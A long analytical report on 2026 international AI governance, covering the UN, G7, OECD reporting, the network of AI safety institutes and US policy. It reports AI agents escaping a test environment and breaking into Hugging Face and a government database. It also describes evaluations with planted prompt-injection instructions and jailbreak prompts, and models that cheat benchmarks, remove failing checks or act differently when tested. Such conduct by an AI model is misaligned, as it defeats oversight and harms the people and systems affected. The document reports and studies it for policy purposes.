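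People who discussed the session with Tanner and colleagues later that month were mildly positive. Several saw progress in a UN discussion moving beyond capacity-building to safety, and more than one thought governments of developing countries had their first real chance to influence the subject. Others found the talks abstract. They also noticed that the dialogue's mandate provides for only one more meeting, while the panel's members serve until 2029.

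### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September, while four years earlier it had come up in only five, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The debate followed an incident in July in which AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health statistics database.

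France, which held the Security Council presidency, convened a meeting the same day. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possibility that people lose control of them. France argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

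Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them with human intentions, monitor them and keep them safe. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for warnings about new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify what others are doing. Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the panel, called for a shared definition of an AI incident.

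Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Safeguards can hinder defenders as well as attackers, and a common standard for frontier models would need to account for this.

Trump had told the Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, contrasts this with the two American executives who were on their way to ask for oversight. Kratsios repeated Trump's phrase to the Council. According to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026), he argued that the United States had already acted to keep frontier development safe and saw no reason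 to pause it or constrain it with new global structures. He said that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people.

### How isolated Washington was

Gold (2026) argues in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the White House and its allies were isolated in wanting faster development without ground rules set by governments. The statements at the Council largely support this. The French foreign minister wanted an international framework to regulate AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted a global governance framework based on consensus. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the UK was working towards "a single set of global principles and standards" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary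 Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

But these governments did not agree on an alternative. The most demanding proposal that month came from Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that they called for mandatory independent testing before companies deploy new frontier models, and for international reporting of incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Digi24's *SUA resping „controlul global” al inteligenței artificiale*, relaying a Politico report, counts 22 countries behind the declaration, about one UN member in nine, and China was not among them. Singapore's foreign minister separately suggested that the UN explore a framework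 convention on AI safeguards, modelled on its approach to climate change, though the UN's climate convention is one of the 66 entries on Trump's January list.

Security Council members had found little common ground a few months earlier. When Slovenia finished its term at the end of 2025, only France, Denmark and Greece joined its statement on AI and international security, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Britain did not join, despite its record on the subject.

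The United States also did not reject every form of cooperation. Kratsios wanted governments to share best practices. Miliband said that the UK's AI Security Institute worked "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading companies. Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Amodei's narrow ban on AI-made biological weapons is also fairly close in purpose to what Trump had proposed in 2025. The White House was nearly alone in opposing global governance on principle, though it was much less isolated in declining to accept a particular global institution.

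The United States remains influential on AI despite its isolation. Christopher Painter, who coordinated cyber policy at the State Department under Obama and Trump, told Politico that other countries' efforts would have limited effect without the United States because so many of the laboratories are based there. The panel's figure for the American share of large-scale computing, 75 per cent, supports his view. Washington can lose a General Assembly vote by 115 votes and still decide whether an agreement applies to the companies that matter. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it can also veto any resolution there.

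### Speed and technical capacity

The best practical argument for Washington's position is that the UN is slow. The Stimson Center describes its procedures as designed "in an era of telegrams", and the panel's history supports that criticism. Almost 22 months passed between the decision to create the panel and its preliminary report. At the rate that report gives, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete would have doubled three to five times in that period. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, said in Geneva that the dialogue would show the UN was not "too slow to act", but a two-day meeting once a year is weak evidence of that.

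The panel has worked faster than the governments that created it. It had already published a brief on the July attack by OpenAI's agents when the Assembly opened in September. Most of the delay came from negotiating the panel's terms and choosing its members, which the UN does not have to repeat for each report. A treaty on frontier AI would take longer because governments would have to negotiate every clause and then ratify the treaty.

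Kratsios also told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". The UN does lack the means to test frontier models. Its panel has no laboratory and no right of access to unreleased systems, so it depends on what companies, universities and national institutes publish. But this is an odd reason to vote against the panel, whose purpose is to help governments understand the technology. Lack of expertise is a reason not to give the UN power to license or inspect models today, but a much weaker reason to oppose a shared scientific report or an incident-reporting system that relies on national institutes for the technical work.

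His fear that dialogue will "drift" towards governance is better founded. The Norwegian and Finnish proposal goes well beyond sharing best practices, and the consultations planned for 2027 give its supporters an obvious place to argue for it. The administration's Action Plan tells American officials to argue for their approach inside such bodies. If Washington sends another working-level delegation when the dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, other governments will find it easier to write the common understandings without the United States.

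## The G7 and the OECD

The G7 is an informal group of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US). The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compares policies and writes standards. Both work by consensus, so the US can block a text or force the other members to rewrite it, whereas at the UN other governments could adopt AI texts over Washington's objections.

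The United States is still a member of the G7 and the OECD, and there is no record of it formally leaving either body's AI work. In May 2026, G7 ministers welcomed the coming US presidency of the group in 2027. That June, State Department and White House officials joined the US business delegation at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting, according to USCIB, an American business association.

But the administration has openly criticized both bodies. In its AI Action Plan, it accuses the UN, the OECD and the G7 of "advocating burdensome regulation", as Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) notes. It also criticizes vague "codes of conduct", in a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press. The G7's main product on frontier AI is a code of conduct. Yet the national contact point added the plan to the OECD's policy database on the day it came out, according to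 the OECD's entry, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The Atlantic Council has since written of a US "pullback" from bodies like the OECD.

### The principles and the code of conduct

OECD ministers adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019, during Trump's first term, and revised them in May 2024. Under the principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights, and be transparent, robust and safe, and someone should be accountable for it. The revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

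The law firm White & Case's *AI Watch* calls the OECD's AI principles the first intergovernmental standard on AI. By July 2021, 46 governments had adopted them, and the G20 had based its own AI principles on them. The principles are part of an OECD recommendation that is not legally binding, and they come with five recommendations for national policy and international cooperation.

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima Process in Japan in May 2023, and by October it had produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code calls for them to look for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, protect model weights from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for ways to monitor whether companies apply the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD responded with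 a public questionnaire.

### How the reporting framework works

The OECD launched the questionnaire on 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after Trump returned to office. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the major firms involved, and says 20 organisations in ten countries tested it before the launch.

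Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses advanced AI can file a report through an online form. Filers include OpenAI and a South Korean preparatory school. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) lists six subjects covered by the first version of the form: identifying and managing risks, transparency, governance, authenticating content, AI safety research, and advancing global interests.

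Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) simplified the form, mainly for smaller firms, and added AI agents. It also separated the roles of model developer, application developer and deployer, so that each organisation can focus on the questions relevant to it.

The organisation confirms that it has internal approval and submits the report, which the OECD publishes in full under the organisation's name. The OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the answers, and that listing an organisation neither endorses its practices nor certifies that it complies with the code. The OECD encourages organisations to update their reports every year but cannot make them do so.

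The first round produced 25 reports, seven of them from American organisations. By 30 November 2026 the OECD had listed 35 reports for 2026, again with seven from the United States. The best-known American developers have filed as follows:

| Company | First report published | Second report published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2025 | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | October 2026 |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | October 2026 |
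| Salesforce | April 2025 | October 2026 |
| Google | April 2025 | Probably October 2026 |
| Amazon | October 2025 | None by 30 November 2026 |
| Meta | None | None |
| xAI | None | None |

By the end of May 2026, more than 50 organisations, including Amazon, had pledged to file under the new version. Six months later, fewer than half of them had filed, and Mistral AI, the leading French developer, had not filed either.

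The OECD drew encouraging conclusions from the first round of reports. *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, an OECD press release reposted by the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY), said that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. But nobody had verified the reports, so they are evidence only of what the companies chose to write about themselves.

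### The G7 texts from Hiroshima to Evian

In May 2023, the G7 leaders at Hiroshima called for international discussions on AI governance and launched a process to promote safe and trustworthy AI. POLITICO's *G7 skirts touchy AI safety discussion* (2025) contrasted this with the summit two years later. The usual wording soon became "safe, secure and trustworthy", which appears in the title of a 2024 G7 action plan on AI at work.

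At Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders changed their wording. The G7 (2025) statement "AI for Prosperity" promotes "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI, and the word "safe" appears only in the title of the 2024 plan, which the leaders cite. They mentioned risks once, when acknowledging developing countries' concerns about "disruption and exclusion", and did not mention governance. They used the Hiroshima Process mainly to give small businesses and their customers more confidence in AI.

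The leaders were still interested in the subject. The 2025 summit produced 2,157 words on digital topics, more than any other summit, according to *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, in G7 France: The Évian Summit. Most of the AI statement was about adoption, skills and energy.

The G7's texts addressed risk again in 2026, mostly as a matter of security. Digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May and adopted a declaration whose first theme is "Promoting Secure AI" (G7, 2026). They recognised that AI models may have design flaws and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and that malicious actors may misuse the models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They wanted "a pro-innovation approach" to these risks. Ministers at Seoul in 2024 had accepted the concern that a model might evade human oversight, but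 the Paris ministers did not repeat it. The UK government's web page for the G7 declaration nevertheless lists the first theme as "AI safety".

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. They adopted nine statements, none devoted to AI, and addressed frontier models in a single paragraph of the statement on economic growth. Citing the models' "rapid advancement of capabilities", they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss opportunities and "potential risks", and asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information. They set no limits on developers and did not ask for tests before release.

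The G7 leaders' strongest safety language was about children. In their *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), they wanted digital platforms to be "safe-by-design" and chatbots to have protective settings for young users by default. They also supported "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes those words as a general agreement on AI, but in the original the evaluations are meant to measure the effect on minors' safety.

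Emmanuel Macron, the host, claimed a broader result in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026). He said that frontier models needed better regulation and that the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards. He expected ministers to finalise this in September. The growth statement's paragraph on frontier models does not mention such a platform, so his remarks are evidence of what France wanted and of what he understood the others to have accepted. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that the leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, but such a decision would not set safety requirements for them.

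### What Washington accepted and resisted

At Kananaskis, the United States accepted a statement that touched on themes that had reportedly put American officials off the Paris text, which it had refused to sign four months earlier. The Kananaskis statement refers to the UN's Global Digital Compact, calls for more women in AI and acknowledges that AI's growth will "produce negative externalities", meaning costs that fall on other people. Trump's officials may have objected less to these ideas in a text that was mostly about economic growth.

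In Paris in 2026, the US also joined the other countries' ministers in commending the revised reporting framework and seeking more participants. This is hard to reconcile with the Action Plan's complaint about codes of conduct, because the framework's purpose is to monitor the use of one.

The clearest case of US resistance is over AI's environmental impact. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that this was a key sticking point with the United States and that the final text dealt only with energy consumption. The French digital minister, Anne Le Henanff, said that Washington had not accepted at the start of the talks that the issue needed discussing, and she counted its acceptance of this by the end as a success.

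The official text is slightly broader than that report suggests, because it also mentions the growing use of natural resources, but it is softer than the Kananaskis statement. In 2025 the leaders wrote that greater AI use would put pressure on electricity grids and produce negative externalities. In 2026 the ministers wrote that greater AI use would put pressure on grids "at current energy production levels", and they attributed the externalities to shortcomings in energy supply and resource efficiency. They added that innovation should make energy systems more reliable.

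The copy published by the University of Toronto's G7 Information Centre has two stray closing brackets in this passage. Negotiators use square brackets to mark wording they have not agreed on, so the governments were probably still arguing over these sentences late in the talks.

It is harder to establish who wanted the word "safe" removed. The old wording remains in texts that did not need every government's approval. In February 2026, ministers from Singapore and South Korea chaired a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that now works within the OECD. The co-chairs' summary, GPAI (2026), still describes the group's mission as promoting AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". Finland used nearly the same words in the OECD's *Statement of the Chair of the 2026 MCM* (2026), which it issued under its "sole responsibility" after the June ministerial meeting.

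The pattern suggests that at least one government did not want the old wording in a joint text. The United States is the obvious candidate after Vance's speech in Paris, though no official text shows that Washington asked for the change. The UK and Canada are also possible candidates, since the UK had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name and Canada, as host, had its own reasons to emphasise adoption.

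Consensus at the OECD had become difficult on issues well beyond AI. Its ministers ended their June 2025 meeting without a unanimous statement, and Costa Rica issued a chair's statement instead, according to a Japanese news item reposted by Todaii. The item links the lack of unanimity to the Trump administration's "America First" policy.

Technical work continued anyway. The OECD (2026) listed three AI products for the June 2026 meeting, including a pilot toolkit for governments and guidance for companies on due diligence, the process of finding and dealing with harm in a company's operations and supply chain. The OECD (2026) reports that two of its committees approved the guidance on 26 January, so the United States evidently did not block it.

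The guidance is voluntary and deliberately "risk-agnostic", which, according to the law firm Freshfields, means it does not prescribe which AI risks companies should put first. TUAC, the trade unions' committee at the OECD, called it "little more than a collection of broadly available information" in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, regretted that the guidance does not list the harms AI can do to people and the environment, but found its practical steps useful.

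Neither critic blames Washington. The Action Plan (ETO AGORA copy) directs the US standards agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to AI risk. Guidance that names no particular risks would suit a government with that policy, but also any government or business lobby that wanted a flexible text.

### Low cost and a common format

One explanation for the reporting framework's survival is that it doesn't require the US government to pass a law, inspect a company or answer for what companies write. A company that dislikes the questions can leave, and Meta and xAI don't take part. The framework also supports the argument that industry can disclose its practices without regulation.

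The lack of obligations cannot fully explain Washington's support for the framework, because the Paris summit statement imposed none either and Washington refused to sign it. The subject also seems to matter, since the framework covers how companies manage risk, not inclusion or the environment. The administration seems willing to support international texts that leave decisions to companies and avoid subjects it dislikes.

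A second view is that the framework, though weak, is useful because it gives companies a common format for disclosure. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), writing for Brookings, found that the first round of reporting had value for companies both internally and externally. The Atlantic Council argues that companies with strong governance have a commercial advantage in countries whose politicians must show that they control the technology. Four large American companies filed a second time after their government had turned against global governance, so they presumably saw some benefit.

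The shared format makes companies' reports less comparable than it seems to. A reader can compare Anthropic's answers with OpenAI's, but there is no report from xAI. The flexibility that attracts companies also makes their reports harder to compare. The division into roles in version 2.0 may make comparison harder still, since a bank that uses a model will concentrate on different questions from the company that built it. The OECD also warns that taking part is not "compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks", so a regulator in Brussels or Tokyo need not accept a report as proof of compliance with its own rules. A company can reuse the work behind its report, but may still have to satisfy each government separately.

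Both views are correct but incomplete. The low cost of filing helps explain why Washington left the framework alone, and the common format helps explain why companies use it. The low cost also limits the format's value, because outside checks would make the reports more credible but filing more expensive and perhaps less acceptable to Washington.

The G7 has not proposed such checks. In Paris, the ministers agreed only to start discussions with the OECD and members of the international network of AI safety institutes on making different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. The US takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will have the main say over whether those discussions stay on the G7's agenda.

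## The network of AI safety institutes

The network that the G7 ministers want to consult is a technical group of ten AI safety institutes and similar government offices, most of which have no power to regulate. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States hosted its launch and was its first chair, so a change in Washington's attitude to technical cooperation should be easier to see here than in most other bodies.

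### The launch in San Francisco

The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy, which had signed the Seoul statement on which the Network is based, were also potential members. But according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, Washington announced in September 2024 that Kenya would take the last place for the time being.

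In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that wanted to advance AI safety, explain the risks of advanced AI to governments and the public, and suggest ways to minimise harm. They planned to share research, develop common practices for testing, agree on how to interpret tests, and involve countries at all levels of development. The statement qualifies all four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and no member promised to test a particular model or hand over a result.

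The members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including being transparent, comprehensive and reproducible. Governments and charities pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices. Even under Biden, American officials presented the Network partly as a help to industry. They hoped it would "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", according to the 2024 launch fact sheet from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body that housed the American institute.

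### Three joint tests

| Published | Led by | Subject | US role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Three public benchmarks on one open model | Co-leader |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Safeguards in ten languages | Not among the listed participants |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | AI agents | None |

For the pilot, three teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers) covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages. The teams knew that the mathematics and reading benchmarks were probably too easy for the model, but they wanted to find out whether three governments could run the same test and get the same result.

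*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the model initially scored 89.9 per cent on the mathematics questions in the Singaporean team's test and 96.4 per cent in the American team's. The teams compared their code and logs, and found that they had extracted answers from the model's output differently and allowed it different lengths of reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 per cent.

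On the reading test, the American team refined its instructions, had the model reason step by step, and scored it at 82.7 out of 100. The British team gave basic instructions and scored it at 73.3. No correction could remove this gap, because neither team had made a mistake. The American team was closer to measuring what the model could do at its best, and the British team was closer to measuring what it did with little help. If a law set a threshold at 80, the same model would be above it in one country and below it in the other.

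The second exercise tested safeguards. Vij (2026) reports in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (prompting a model to bypass its safeguards). Both people and a language model graded the answers.

The institutes' third exercise tested agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes gave two models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly criminal, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, a file or web page contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third kind looked harmless but had a trap, such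 as a request to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password.

The larger model passed about 46 per cent of the time on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent. These rates reflect both dangerous behaviour and other failures, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to operate its tools. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks ended in such failures. Each model attempted each task once per language, so a difference of two percentage points represents about three tasks.

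The results for the automated judges are more useful. Two other models graded the agents, and their pass or fail verdicts differed from those of human graders in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model and language. The judges were usually too lenient. When an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, they classed the request as harmless. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

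Members did not share the work equally in these joint exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded every member's role and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya graded Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and wrote fraud tasks in the third, but there is no record of it running a model in either. There is no record of Canada doing so either, so national wealth does not explain the division. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

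Accounts differ on when the United States stopped taking part in the Network's testing exercises. Adan and colleagues list it as absent only from the third, but neither Vij nor the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists an American body among the participants in the second. The second exercise was published three weeks after Trump's inauguration, so an American team may have helped with earlier stages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, American officials still attended the directors' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, for which the Network published the third exercise.

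Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise by the whole Network. Singapore and South Korea continued on their own. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes their test of whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding, when there is no attacker.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also promised that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025) found this language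 "somewhat contradictory" and saw a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept much of the old institute's work. It still makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates their models for dangers to national security. The old institute had set up a taskforce on those dangers with the defence and energy departments in November 2024. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

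CAISI also gained tasks unusual for an AI safety institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, look for backdoors in them and track international competition. It must also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". Other members of the Network therefore work with a body whose mandate includes opposing some of their governments' laws.

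CAISI has a narrower remit than the old institute, which published a report on synthetic content and drafted guidance for developers on the misuse of their models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) records that a second version of the guidance was released for comment in January 2025. Lutnick's statement mentions neither subject. It limits the national security evaluations to "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The examples do not include a model evading human oversight, which had also worried ministers at Seoul, and the statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems. The list of examples is open, however, so CAISI may still study such behaviour in American models.

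The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, before its US counterpart became CAISI. It was therefore not copying the American name, though Vance had made Washington's dislike of the word "safety" plain in Paris a few days before the British change. The new name fits the institute's role in the third joint test, where it led the cybersecurity strand.

### The San Diego meeting

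CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. There the Network confirmed its current name. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reports that a draft document described this as a "re-focus" of the Network's priorities. The UK took on a new role as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the changes to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name.

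On 13 February 2026, the members published what they had agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that few scientists would dispute. For example, evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures.

Members and companies had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, an account of how the ability being tested could lead to real-world harm. Some participants pointed out that many tests, such as those on public benchmarks, do not measure risk. But in 2024 the same ten members had wanted a shared scientific basis for assessing risks.

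On the 13th, a day after voting against the members of the UN's scientific panel, the United States praised international consensus. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". NIST also credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, seven months before CAISI existed under that name. The US government presents the Network as its own work, but does not talk about the UN panel that way.

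### The first best-practice document

In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance. It is written for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), published under the Network's new initials, takes an evaluator through the work in order:

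1. Decide why the test is needed, and define precisely what it should measure.
2. Choose existing benchmarks that fit. Check that they are not too easy to separate the best models, and that the models have not seen the questions in training.
3. Score every model by the same criteria. Prompts may differ between models if the aim is to find each one's best performance.
4. Divide the questions into separate sets. As a rule of thumb, use two to five for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final result.
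5. Try a small run first. Keep full logs, with the model version, the provider and all settings.
6. Read a sample of the transcripts and check the automated grader against human judgement.

The fourth step matters because an evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts on the same questions ends up measuring the effect of the adjustments. The last step is partly a search for cheating. Models sometimes look up benchmark answers online or remove checks they are failing, and some behave differently when they detect a test.

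The Network's guidance draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft published on 30 January 2026 for technical staff who run automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network follows the first two parts closely and refers readers to the draft for detail at almost every step. It also takes its three design principles (comparable results, realistic conditions and controlled costs) from the draft. It adds more on capability elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, where the American and British teams had diverged in the pilot.

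The members left five topics out of scope: the interpretation of results, agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and tests of a model's propensities (how likely it is to behave in a certain way). An evaluator could therefore follow every step and still not know whether a model would deceive its users or whether a determined attacker could get past its safeguards. The Network plans to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

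Individual members have published on three of the open questions from San Diego. France advises evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test could change. Canada argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold dangerous details such as chemical or biological test data. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends testing a product in the setting where people will use it. UK AISI's list has no paper on risk models.

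### How far the work changed

In 2024 the Network's members described their purpose as understanding risks and minimising harm. By 2026 they described it as building "internationally recognised approaches for measuring and evaluating advanced AI capabilities" and supporting trusted adoption. Involving poorer countries is no longer a separate priority, although the eight agreed points still include attention to languages and cultures.

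The Network's outputs changed less, and not all of the change came at San Diego. The 2024 pilot already focused on method and used questions unrelated to safety. The second and third exercises went further into fraud, crime and cyberattacks. Since the renaming, the Network has returned to method, and the 2026 guidance is in some ways a fuller write-up of the pilot. The main loss is joint work on dangerous behaviour, which now seems to depend on pairs of members such as Singapore and South Korea.

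The United States stopped contributing to joint tests but stayed involved in the work it valued. This broke no commitment, because the mission statement said only that members "may" test together. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, supplied the draft behind the guidance and wrote a paper with UK AISI on analysing test logs. UK AISI still listed the United States as a member in July 2026, though a website list is weak evidence because it can be out of date.

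"Staying while narrowing the agenda" is the closest match among the five forms of withdrawal. NIST says the consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts, which suggests strong American influence. But the UK had also dropped "safety" from its institute's name and now coordinates the Network, and it is unclear from the published accounts who proposed the change. The other members may have accepted a narrower agenda to keep the Americans in, or they may have preferred it.

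### Technical work without policy

The Network may have survived because it makes no policy. A government can help decide how to divide up test questions without conceding anything about regulation, and it gains from tests that other countries trust. This would partly explain why Washington could oppose the UN panel and support the Network in the same week. But the UN panel cannot make policy either, so membership is probably also part of the reason. The Network's other nine members are allies and partners of the United States, and China is not among them.

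The work also involves more policy than the network's members suggest. Choosing which harms to test for is a policy decision, and the leading institutes mostly made it in the joint exercises. The results can also end up in law. The guidance notes that the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. An American draft may therefore make it easier to apply the sort of regulation that CAISI must argue against.

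The argument against a purely technical body is that it cannot respond to an emergency. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the same month the Network completed guidance that excludes agents. Neither the Network's mission statement nor the guidance gives members a way to alert each other, call for an urgent test or ask a developer to stop. Membership does not entitle an institute to examine a model, nor does it protect institutes against a US block on foreign testing of frontier models.

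Defenders can reply that measurement prepares governments for an emergency. For part of October and November 2024, three expert teams met weekly to reconcile their scores on tests that included school mathematics, using a model that anyone could download. Governments that had to do this during a crisis would lose days arguing over whose figures were right. That is a good reason to continue the technical work, but the critics are right that the preparation has to cover agents, and so far it does not.

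Giving the Network emergency duties might lead the United States to leave, and most of the companies whose models the other members would need to test are American. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the summer's AI meetings saw a need for independent evaluators beyond the safety institutes, and the Network's guidance should help to train them. A separate body could handle incident reporting, as the Norwegian and Finnish leaders proposed in September, but it would still need American companies to report incidents.

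## Pax Silica and US control of allied access to frontier models

The Network's members need American companies' models for much of their work, and in 2026 the US government twice restricted foreign access to such models. In June it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. In September the press reported that it had asked developers to withhold new models from foreign testing bodies. Meanwhile, Washington was offering its allies places in a supply-chain coalition, shared investment and the chance to buy American technology. None of these offers is known to include a right to examine frontier models or to continue using them.

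### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

Pax Silica is a US-led, non-binding coalition on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to finished chips. The State Department launched it in December 2025. Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026), an article on a partisan Irish site, lists the first seven signatories as the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tug-of-War*, from the newsletter AI Central, reports that ten more partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined around a second summit in Washington in late June 2026, and puts the total at 24.

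Pax Silica members can invest jointly in AI projects, and the US encourages them to coordinate their export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. Coordination matters to Washington because Japan and the Netherlands make some of the machines that advanced chip factories need. If only the United States refuses to sell to China, Chinese buyers can try to buy from its allies.

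At the June summit, a larger group, the governments of 35 countries and regions, signed a looser text called the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, usually known as the AI Opportunity Statement. Outlook India lists its subjects as AI innovation, research, computing infrastructure, energy, critical minerals and related technologies. The State Department describes signing as agreement on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States, and Stanciuc calls this symbolic.

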